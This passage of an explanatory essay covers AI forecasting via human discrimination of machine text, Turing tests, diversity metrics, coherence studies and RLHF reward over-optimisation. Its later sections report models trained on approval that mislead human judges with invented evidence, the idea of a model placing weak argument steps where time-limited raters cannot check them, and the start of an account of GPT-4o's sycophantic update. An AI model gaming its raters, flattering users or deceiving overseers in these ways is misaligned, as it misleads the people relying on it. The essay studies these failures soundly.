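In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere made the related objection that people who update too slowly could notice this and correct for it. Under the formula, a judge with a slowdown of 10 feels 90% sure only once the evidence has reached odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. Anyone who played a few rounds would discover that their 90% guesses were almost always right, and would start answering earlier. The alternative description, in which the judge sees a tenth of the evidence, avoids this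 problem and is probably better.

Sempere thought that judges also misread evidence, counting a sign of human authorship as a sign of a machine. Such a judge might quickly become 90% sure of the wrong answer, which a single slowdown factor can't describe.

He was also concerned about models that write almost perfectly but occasionally produce something no person would write. Suppose this happens at one token in a hundred, and the model otherwise matches human text exactly. The formula, using the error measured on human text, predicts that an ideal judge will need about 175 tokens. The judge would actually need about 90 on average, because a single impossible token shows that the text isn't human. A factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties. The bigger problem is that people spot a glaring mistake immediately but may never notice a slight excess of commas. If later models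 make fewer glaring mistakes but keep their subtle habits, the slowdown will rise as they improve, whereas the forecast assumes that it stays constant.

Commenters on Barnett's post questioned whether E is the entropy of human text or only the limit for one type of model trained on one collection of data. Barnett agreed that E and the entropy probably differ in practice, partly because the models can use only a limited stretch of earlier text. This limit matters particularly for coherence, because a contradiction with text outside that stretch adds almost nothing to the measured error. The formula can therefore predict that a long text will pass as human even though its ending contradicts its beginning.

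The calculation assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics stay the same over time and that one long enough sample represents the whole. Under this assumption, evidence accumulates at a steady average rate. Sempere found the assumption a reasonable approximation but wondered whether it holds for texts that report new discoveries. It may also fail for long texts such as novels, because later pages have more earlier text to contradict.

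Other commenters doubted that scientific writing is a good test of scientific ability. A significant discovery goes beyond all earlier papers, so imitating those papers may measure only how well a model repeats what people already know. An equation that fits on one line may take years to find, so the length of a text is a poor guide to how much reasoning went into it. Science also depends on experiments, which require contact with the world. Barnett largely accepted the point about experiments and said he mainly wanted to predict when models could think reliably over long sequences. On novelty, he replied that GPT-3.5 could already write new poems, so a model that learns to imitate text isn't limited to repeating it. This is a fair answer for poetry, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of science.

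The scaling law also comes from general internet text. One commenter pointed out that developers may already have used most of the available scientific papers. Adding other kinds of writing could then lower the average error without making the model better at science. Barnett agreed that he would need scaling data from scientific work, which he didn't have. He called the method very speculative and thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He still preferred it to the main alternative, which estimated the compute requirement partly from the human brain and gave a range spanning more than twenty powers of ten.

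### Models that no longer imitate people

The Direct Approach suits models trained only to predict human text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which favours answers that people or programs score highly. This can make a model better at a task while making its writing less like human writing.

Even a small change of style can make a model easy to recognise. Suppose that people use a certain word once in a thousand tokens, and that reinforcement leads a model to use it once in a hundred. This difference alone gives an ideal judge about 0.014 nats of evidence per token. To pass as human for the length of a 5,600-token paper with a slowdown of 50, the model can have a total gap of only 0.016 nats per token. The one word therefore accounts for most of the allowed gap, even though the paper may be just as good scientifically.

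The upper bound still holds in principle, because Barnett and Besiroglu never claimed that a competent model must be indistinguishable from people. Barnett writes explicitly in his post that transformative models need not copy human behaviour exactly. But the bound becomes less informative if developers can reach the same ability in another way with much less compute. The scaling law, like a trend in perplexity, also doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning.

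The method works less well for tracking progress, because a model could write better papers every year while judges still recognise it after two paragraphs. A chart of its passing length would then show no improvement. Guessing the slowdown from a chatbot's coherence, as the commenter did with ChatGPT, adds to the confusion because it uses the length over which a model trained with reinforcement learning makes sense in a formula for how long a model trained to imitate human text can pass as human.

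### Has anyone measured the slowdown factor?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the slowdown. On its page, Epoch AI still describes it as perhaps the most subjective parameter, and says there are no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can distinguish human text from a model's. Many experiments have tested whether people can recognise machine writing, but researchers can't calculate the slowdown from the percentage of correct guesses unless they also know how quickly an ideal judge would have succeeded.

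Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that could supply the number. Volunteers press a key to reveal a text one word at a time, and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They earn rewards for deciding quickly and for being right about 90% of the time. After the volunteers have practised, researchers compare how many tokens they need with how many an ideal judge would need. Repeating this with several models would also test whether the slowdown is constant.

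Suppose the volunteers need 350 tokens to recognise Chinchilla. The slowdown is then 49 with the published constants and 31 with the refit, because the two sets give different figures for the ideal judge. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring how the required length changes with model size instead of calculating a slowdown. If the slowdown is constant, both sets of constants imply that a model with a thousand times the training compute should pass as human for about three times as long. Models trained only to predict text would provide the cleanest test, and a much faster or slower increase would show that the forecast's central relationship was wrong.

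## What human judges notice and what they miss

No one has measured the slowdown factor, but researchers have run many discrimination tests, in which people try to tell machine-written text from human writing. With recent models, the results depend more on who is judging than on which model wrote the text. Readers also often decide for reasons that have little to do with coherence.

### Readers without practice

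*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a test in which about 80 people in the United States guessed whether a model had written news articles of around 500 words. They were right 88% of the time about articles from a much smaller model that the team had deliberately set up to write badly. With GPT-3's articles they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

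Two of the published examples suggest that contradictions didn't help readers much in spotting machine-written articles. The article that fooled the most people, with only 12% of verdicts correct, is about a split in the United Methodist Church. According to its subtitle and first sentence, conservatives will form a new denomination, but a few lines later the people planning to leave are those who oppose stricter rules against gay clergy. In the article that readers found easiest to identify, with only 61% of verdicts correct, the actor Joaquin Phoenix insists that he will wear a tuxedo, and a television host replies that he could have worn the tuxedo. Most readers probably missed these contradictions, though a reader could have noticed them and still guessed wrong, because human journalists make mistakes too.

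Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, ran a larger test with 780 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker read five stories, local news articles or recipes, cut to just over 100 words, and chose one of four answers from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Workers were right 57.9% of the time when telling human text from GPT-2 text, and 49.9% when telling it from GPT-3 text. In the GPT-3 tests, workers guessed "human" about two thirds of the time, and agreement between them was close to zero after correcting for chance. Yet they were about as confident as the workers who judged GPT-2.

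In a sample of 150 explanations that workers gave for their judgements, Clark and colleagues found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and tone, as about content. Workers cited the same features, including grammatical errors, as evidence for both human and machine authorship. One worker, reading a story written by GPT-3, thought that a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

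Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups of workers. Written advice raised accuracy to 52%, practice with pairs of human and machine texts to 53%, and three practice texts with answers and explanations to 55%, the only statistically significant improvement. This last kind of training also raised the share of comments about content from 25% to 50%. The extra attention to content may have helped so little partly because a 100-word text contains few contradictions to find.

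Newer models haven't made it easier for the general public to tell machine text from human text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts by people and six language models, and rated the human and machine texts as equally likely to be human. After about 30 texts, participants became less accurate and answered "fake" more often, apparently because they were tired. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-introductions were written by people or models, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites a study of poetry in which readers did slightly worse than chance, and rated the machine's poems above human ones for rhythm and beauty.

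Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which spine surgeons couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written applicants' personal statements, and another in which therapists couldn't distinguish a model's psychological advice from an expert's. German university lecturers did a little better with academic writing, recognising 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones.

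### Readers who write with chatbots

Experience with machine text does help. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers $2 per article to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and for each of these a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The freelancers had to explain each verdict in a paragraph, which made it hard to skip the reading.

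OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote half of the first 60 articles. The four freelancers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing recognised 57% of the machine-written articles, but also labelled 52% of the human ones machine-written. The five who often wrote with chatbots recognised 93% and mislabelled only 4% of the human articles. These five then judged four more sets of 60, including articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by OpenAI's o1-pro, a reasoning model none of them had seen before. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong about one. They received no training and never learned which of their verdicts were right.

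Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because the first had done so well. But they chose those four for their similar background, before seeing them judge any articles, so the result doesn't come only from picking lucky guessers.

The difference is most likely due to feedback. People who write with a chatbot every day read a lot of text that they know is machine-written, while ordinary readers rarely find out whether their suspicions were correct. The inexperienced freelancers mistook any fancy word for evidence of a machine, and thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically, when the opposite is true. The experienced ones knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also looked for formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic conclusions, and noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where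 a model varies the verb.

Almost none of these signs concern coherence. An article can call something a testament to human ingenuity in every paragraph and still make sense. Discrimination tests can therefore be misleading about coherence. Untrained readers may judge a text that contradicts itself to be human-written, and practised readers may identify a coherent text as machine-written by its style.

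### Passing as a person in conversation

A Turing test lets judges ask questions, which ought to make hidden weaknesses easier to find. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. They gave some models only brief instructions and also told others to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

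| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o at passing as human, although GPT-4o is far more capable by any ordinary standard. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its result without making it more capable. Judges most often justified their choices by the style of the messages or the flow of the conversation, and rarely by knowledge or reasoning. Some of the most accurate judges picked the human because that person didn't know something any AI would know, so a modern model has to hide some of what it can do to pass.

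The judges' experience had less effect here than in Russell and colleagues' study. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes an earlier public test in which judges did better if they knew more about language models or had played more games. The 2025 study found no consistent effect of chatbot use or knowledge about language models. However, each person judged only four games, and the persona's slang probably removed many of the signs that give away articles written by a model. People can also use chatbots often without using them to write.

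### What the choice of judges does to a trend

The table gives the share of correct verdicts in the studies of written text. The figure for Russell and colleagues is the average of the accuracy on human articles and the accuracy on machine articles.

| Judges | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| US participants, 2020 | GPT-3 | 52% |
| Crowd workers, 2021 | GPT-2 | 58% |
| Crowd workers, 2021 | GPT-3 | 50% |
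| Freelancers who rarely write with chatbots, 2025 | GPT-4o | 52% |
| Freelancers who often do, 2025 | GPT-4o | 94% |

A chart based on untrained readers' judgements would show models reaching human level with GPT-3 and making no progress afterwards. The five experienced freelancers' judgements would put GPT-4o, a much better model, far below human level, so a single slowdown factor couldn't describe both groups.

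Even with a random sample of the public, results would be hard to compare over time, because more people now write with chatbots. Suppose that practised readers are right 94% of the time and everyone else 52%. If the practised group grows from 5% to 40% of the sample, overall accuracy rises from 54% to 69%, and the same model seems less human-like than before.

The measured progress also depends on how the verdicts are combined. By majority vote, the five freelancers caught all of GPT-4o's articles and 97% of o1-pro's, so the newer model's articles seem barely harder to detect. The average share that each freelancer caught fell further, from 93% to 79%, but nearly all of that drop comes from one person, who trusted informal writing too much and caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles.

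Turing test results are also hard to compare across studies. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games in the 2023 study and 54% in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), and GPT-4.5 reached 73% in 2025. In the first two studies, each judge talked to a single partner, and real people passed as human only 66% or 67% of the time. In the third, judges had to choose between a person and a machine, so a model that did as well as people would score 50%. Part of the apparent rise may come from this change and from better instructions to the models.

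### What a judge of single texts can't see

Suppose that people asked for the first line of a story use ten different openings equally often, and a model always uses the same one of the ten. Someone who reads a single line by the model will find it normal and can only guess who wrote it. Someone who knew which opening the model uses would answer "machine" for that opening and "human" for the other nine. If half the lines come from people, they would be wrong only 5% of the time, when a person happened to write the model's opening.

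Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proposed a score that reveals this lack of variety. Like Barnett and Besiroglu later, they start from an ideal judge, who attributes each text to the source more likely to have written it. The score is twice this judge's error rate, and ranges from 0, for a model that is always recognisable, to 1, for a perfect imitation. In the example above, it is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

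For each text, the ideal judge needs only the probability that the model would write it and the probability that a person would. The model's probability is usually easy to compute. Nobody knows the human probability, so Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 crowd workers rate how typical each text was and averaged the ratings. In a check on short Reddit comments, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the comments' real frequency.

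A simple program then plays the judge. For each text, it looks up the 16 other texts with the most similar pair of numbers and guesses the source that most of them share. The result is called HUSE, for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation:

HUSE = 2 × error rate using [log(model's probability) / length of text, average human rating]

HUSE-Q is the same calculation with the human rating alone, and measures quality. The difference between them shows how much the model's probabilities help in recognising it, and gives a score for diversity:

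HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

Hashimoto and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely words. At 1.0, the software picks words according to the model's probabilities, and lower values make likely words even more likely.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
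| Writing headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| News sentences | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

(Diversity can slightly exceed 1 because of chance in small samples.)

Lowering the temperature raised a headline-writing model's human ratings from mediocre to nearly as good as those of human-written headlines. But HUSE fell by half, because the model had stopped producing many of the headlines people write. For a story about the Buffalo Bills firing their president, a journalist wrote "NFL's Bills shake up front office", which the model was very unlikely to produce. Raters found the model's plainer headline equally typical.

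The news sentences come from a model published in 2016 and trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, the newspaper collection that Shen and colleagues used a year later. A score of 0.86 means that even a judge who could see the model's probabilities would be wrong 43% of the time. So a model was already close to human level on single sentences when Shen and colleagues predicted another 10 to 20 years of research, although the two experiments asked raters different questions.

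HUSE is less practical today because many companies don't publish the probabilities their models assign to a text. It also penalizes every departure from human variety, which makes sense for stories but not for a question with one right answer. Showing raters several of a model's answers to the same prompt would be a rough substitute. Hashimoto and colleagues rejected this as expensive, but it would reveal when a model gives every story the same plot.

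### The ceiling on short texts

Human ratings also become less able to detect improvement as models approach a perfect score. Suppose a new model gives half as many incoherent replies as its predecessor. If the share of sensible replies rises from 60% to 80%, researchers need about 80 rated replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If it rises from 98% to 99%, they need about 2,300 from each. If raters also mistakenly reject 3% of flawless replies, they need about 7,000. That error rate is plausible, since Meena's raters rejected 3% of what real people said.

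*Can Humans Tell?* gives an example of a saturated measure. Readers rated how human short news texts seemed, and they rated those by small open models, some with only 7 billion parameters, no differently from GPT-4o's. Coherence ratings of such texts would probably not distinguish the models either.

Longer texts make the differences between models visible again, up to a point. The next table compares two hypothetical models, one that contradicts itself once every 10,000 words on average and another that does so once every 20,000, with the contradictions scattered at random.

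| Length of text | Free of contradictions, first model | Free of contradictions, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 98% | 99% |
| 10,000 words | 37% | 61% |
| 100,000 words | less than 0.01% | 0.7% |

At the length of a novel, both models fail nearly every time, so raters would have to count contradictions instead. Longer texts don't save much reading either. Telling the models apart takes about 65 texts of 10,000 words from each, or 650,000 words, compared with about 460,000 words of short replies if raters make no mistakes. The better reason to use long texts is that they can contain errors short ones can't, such as a character who dies in chapter three and returns in chapter twenty.

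The discrimination tests offer little evidence about such errors because the texts were short. Clark and colleagues' texts were about 100 words long, Russell and colleagues' were under 1,000, and the typical Turing test lasted eight messages. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that people recognise machine text more easily in longer passages. Brown and colleagues found that readers failed to recognise GPT-3's 500-word articles, but also wrote that the model started to lose coherence over sufficiently long passages and sometimes contradicted itself. Current models keep track of far more text, so these findings are weak evidence of how they would do with a novel.

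Reading a 100,000-word novel takes around seven hours, and few readers will remember every detail of chapter three by chapter twenty. Researchers could estimate how much readers miss by planting contradictions in the text. If readers found 40% of the planted contradictions and marked eight others, the model would have written about 20 in total, including those eight. The estimate assumes that planted contradictions are as easy to spot as natural ones. Published novels would need the same test, since human authors also lose track of their plots.

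### Do smarter systems behave more coherently?

Where ratings still differ between models, more capable models have mostly written more coherent text. Dou and colleagues' annotators, for example, marked fewer incoherent passages in the writing of larger models. A 2023 survey that seems to show the opposite concerns a different kind of coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He was responding to the fear that a very intelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal. To test the theory, he asked four people to list 60 entities between them: machine learning models, non-human organisms, famous people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five other people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell any of them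 the hypothesis. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The coherence question had three parts: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as pursuing a single fixed goal, how well it fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Critics have pointed out that the first two parts favour simple things. A thermostat does one job, so one goal describes it well. Google does thousands, but that doesn't mean it works against itself, which is what the third part is about. A person who keeps making and breaking the same resolution is incoherent in this third sense, however simple their goals.

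The way people chose the entities may also have produced some of the pattern. An institution can become famous by being clever or by being single-minded, so famous institutions that lack one quality are likely to have the other, even if the two are unrelated among institutions in general. Only eleven people did the ranking, so the survey is better evidence of how people use the word "coherent" than of how intelligent systems behave.

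Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took up the theory with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author, and measured something else. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error (mean squared error). Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 90 has an error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 99 half the time and 101 the other half has an error of only 1, all of it from variance. Its error-incoherence is therefore 1, the maximum, even though it is much more accurate than the first model.

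Hägele and colleagues tested several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the team calls the second trend noisy.

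Anthropic presented this work as testing the survey's hypothesis by direct measurement. A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the new definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A highly capable model that makes very few errors could be extremely "incoherent" and still pursue a harmful goal. The post also argues that most of the experiments on model size found that coherence stayed the same or increased, and that the paper's summary played this down.

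One commenter on the post added that randomness is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses. Someone replying for the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. A later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". It also applies this label to the 2023 survey's rankings, although nobody in that survey was asked about variance or error.

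Neither study tests whether a text makes sense to a reader. Suppose a model writes 30 internally consistent stories about Mara, but she is a baker in one, a pilot in another and a judge in a third. The stories vary a great deal, but a rater would find each one coherent. If the model instead wrote the contradictory bakery passage 30 times, word for word, a careful rater would reject every copy despite the lack of variance.

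## Training a model to please its raters

Developers use people's judgements both to train models and to evaluate them, so a chatbot's high rating may partly reflect training to get high ratings. Training on ratings has made models more useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer for superficial reasons, and a score can keep rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

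### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version, in which people picked the best of four outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar method to summaries of Reddit posts.

The researchers first paid people to read pairs of summaries and choose the better one, which produced about 65,000 comparisons. They then trained a reward model, a language model altered to output a score instead of text. It learns to predict people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaderboards also use, but here each score r belongs to a single text rather than to a model. If one text scores one point higher than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time.

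Once trained, the reward model can score summaries that no person has read. In the last step, the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

The reward model has only learned from a narrow range of summaries, so its scores may be meaningless for very different text. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

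reward = r − β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

In their main runs β was 0.05, so a summary loses one point if the trained model is about 500 million times as likely to write it as the original model was. Token probabilities multiply, so making each token in a 48-token summary about 50% more likely is enough to reach that ratio.

People preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the users' about 65% of the time.

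### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Each answer kept takes n times as much computation.

Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far either method has moved a model. Here it compares whole answers from the new system with answers from the original model, whereas the perplexity forecasts compared a model's text with human text, token by token. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.2 nats for the best of 64 answers and 5.2 for the best of 512. Stiennon and colleagues' two final trained models were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. Best-of-n would need about 180 million answers per post to reach 18 nats.

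But a model that moves further doesn't necessarily please people more. When a trained model and best-of-n selection earned the same average reward, people judged their summaries about equally good, although the trained model had moved further.

### When the score and the quality part ways

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties, using an earlier version of their reward model, and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first, but with more optimisation people liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. Summaries from a heavily over-optimised model were long, odd and poor, but still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

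Measuring this curve precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, and they then optimised language models against these proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed two formulas:

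Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The next table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
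|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With these constants, picking the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than picking the best of four. A developer who saw only the proxy's score would not notice this, because that score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

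Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than guessing. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early. Larger language models did not over-optimise more, though the team tried only two sizes.

Some newer training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

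*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds ln M, up to a constant, further optimisation doesn't improve performance without more comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

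In all three of these studies, a model replaces the human judges. They show what happens when a reward model fails to match the gold model's scores, but not what happens when those scores are wrong. If people reward flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will score flattery highly too, and the curve will show it as quality. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

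### Four ways for a rating to go wrong

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which Gao and colleagues use to interpret their curves.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a story's rating is its true quality plus luck, such as a lenient rater, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A story rated two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average. Choosing higher-rated stories still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises ratings. This variant alone can't explain why quality eventually falls.

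Gao and colleagues attribute most of that fall to extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that holds for ordinary texts breaks down for extreme ones. If all the summaries in the training data have between 24 and 48 tokens, the longer ones may usually be better because they include more of the post. A reward model that learns that longer is better will give its highest scores to rambling summaries that are longer than any in its training data.

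In causal Goodhart, a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so good summaries of them often end with a question. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller of their two reward models scored the version with the pointless question higher about 66% of the time, while the larger one scored the original higher 75% of the time.

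Adversarial Goodhart would require a model that deliberately manipulates its score. For example, a chatbot might work out that raters have three minutes per answer, and put the weakest step of its argument where it would take ten minutes to check. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models, and models have become far more capable since 2022.

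### Superficial features that win people over

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how different errors affect human ratings of a text's quality. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5. Another group marked each text for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, self-contradiction and refusal to answer. Refusals lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so training a model on such ratings would only weakly reward factual accuracy.

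The team then generated 1,500 texts, some with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, or to use either complex or simple language. They carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them when the text sounded assertive. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This doesn't establish that sounding confident causes higher ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident.

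Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, gave more assertive answers than other models with similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have raised its assertiveness more than its quality, but the models also differed in other ways.

People also tend to prefer longer texts. Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave published summaries of news articles 5.54 out of 7, and the first three sentences of each article 6.23. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the summaries, and correcting for length reduced their score to 5.68, which removes about four fifths of the lead. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer summary can cover more.

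The reward model exaggerated people's preference for longer summaries. When one person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. When edits made summaries longer, the model preferred the new version 89% of the time, about as often as people did. Formatting had a smaller effect than length on Chatbot Arena's votes, according to the analysis behind its style control. Landgrebe and Smith cite research in which language models acting as judges also favoured long answers, citations and formatting, regardless of whether the content was correct.

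### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval can make people worse at spotting its mistakes. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The team trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether each program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

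The team then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
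| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

(The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Training on correctness itself did improve accuracy, and the resulting model misled people far less often. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

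Training changed the model's arguments in ways that matter for coherence ratings. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. Afterwards, it stuck to one answer more often. It also invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its mistakes about cause and effect were harder to notice.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The software cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the language model couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models received the question and the argument but none of the story, so they couldn't have identified a correct answer. The language model therefore had almost no chance to learn to answer correctly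 and could only learn to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems fragile, and they can't attribute it to the missing text alone. They replicated only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluation. Some of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

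Wen and colleagues defended the reward models' limited information as part of the design, since real raters have limited information too. This is a reasonable description of some rating jobs, but the paper didn't mention it, and no careful developer would train a model on questions it can't answer.

The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence about what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward can tell right answers from wrong ones. The 45 judges did accept more wrong answers, regardless of why the model wrote them. The flawed conditions may also resemble future ones, because a rater who doesn't understand a difficult proof is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the story.

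### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

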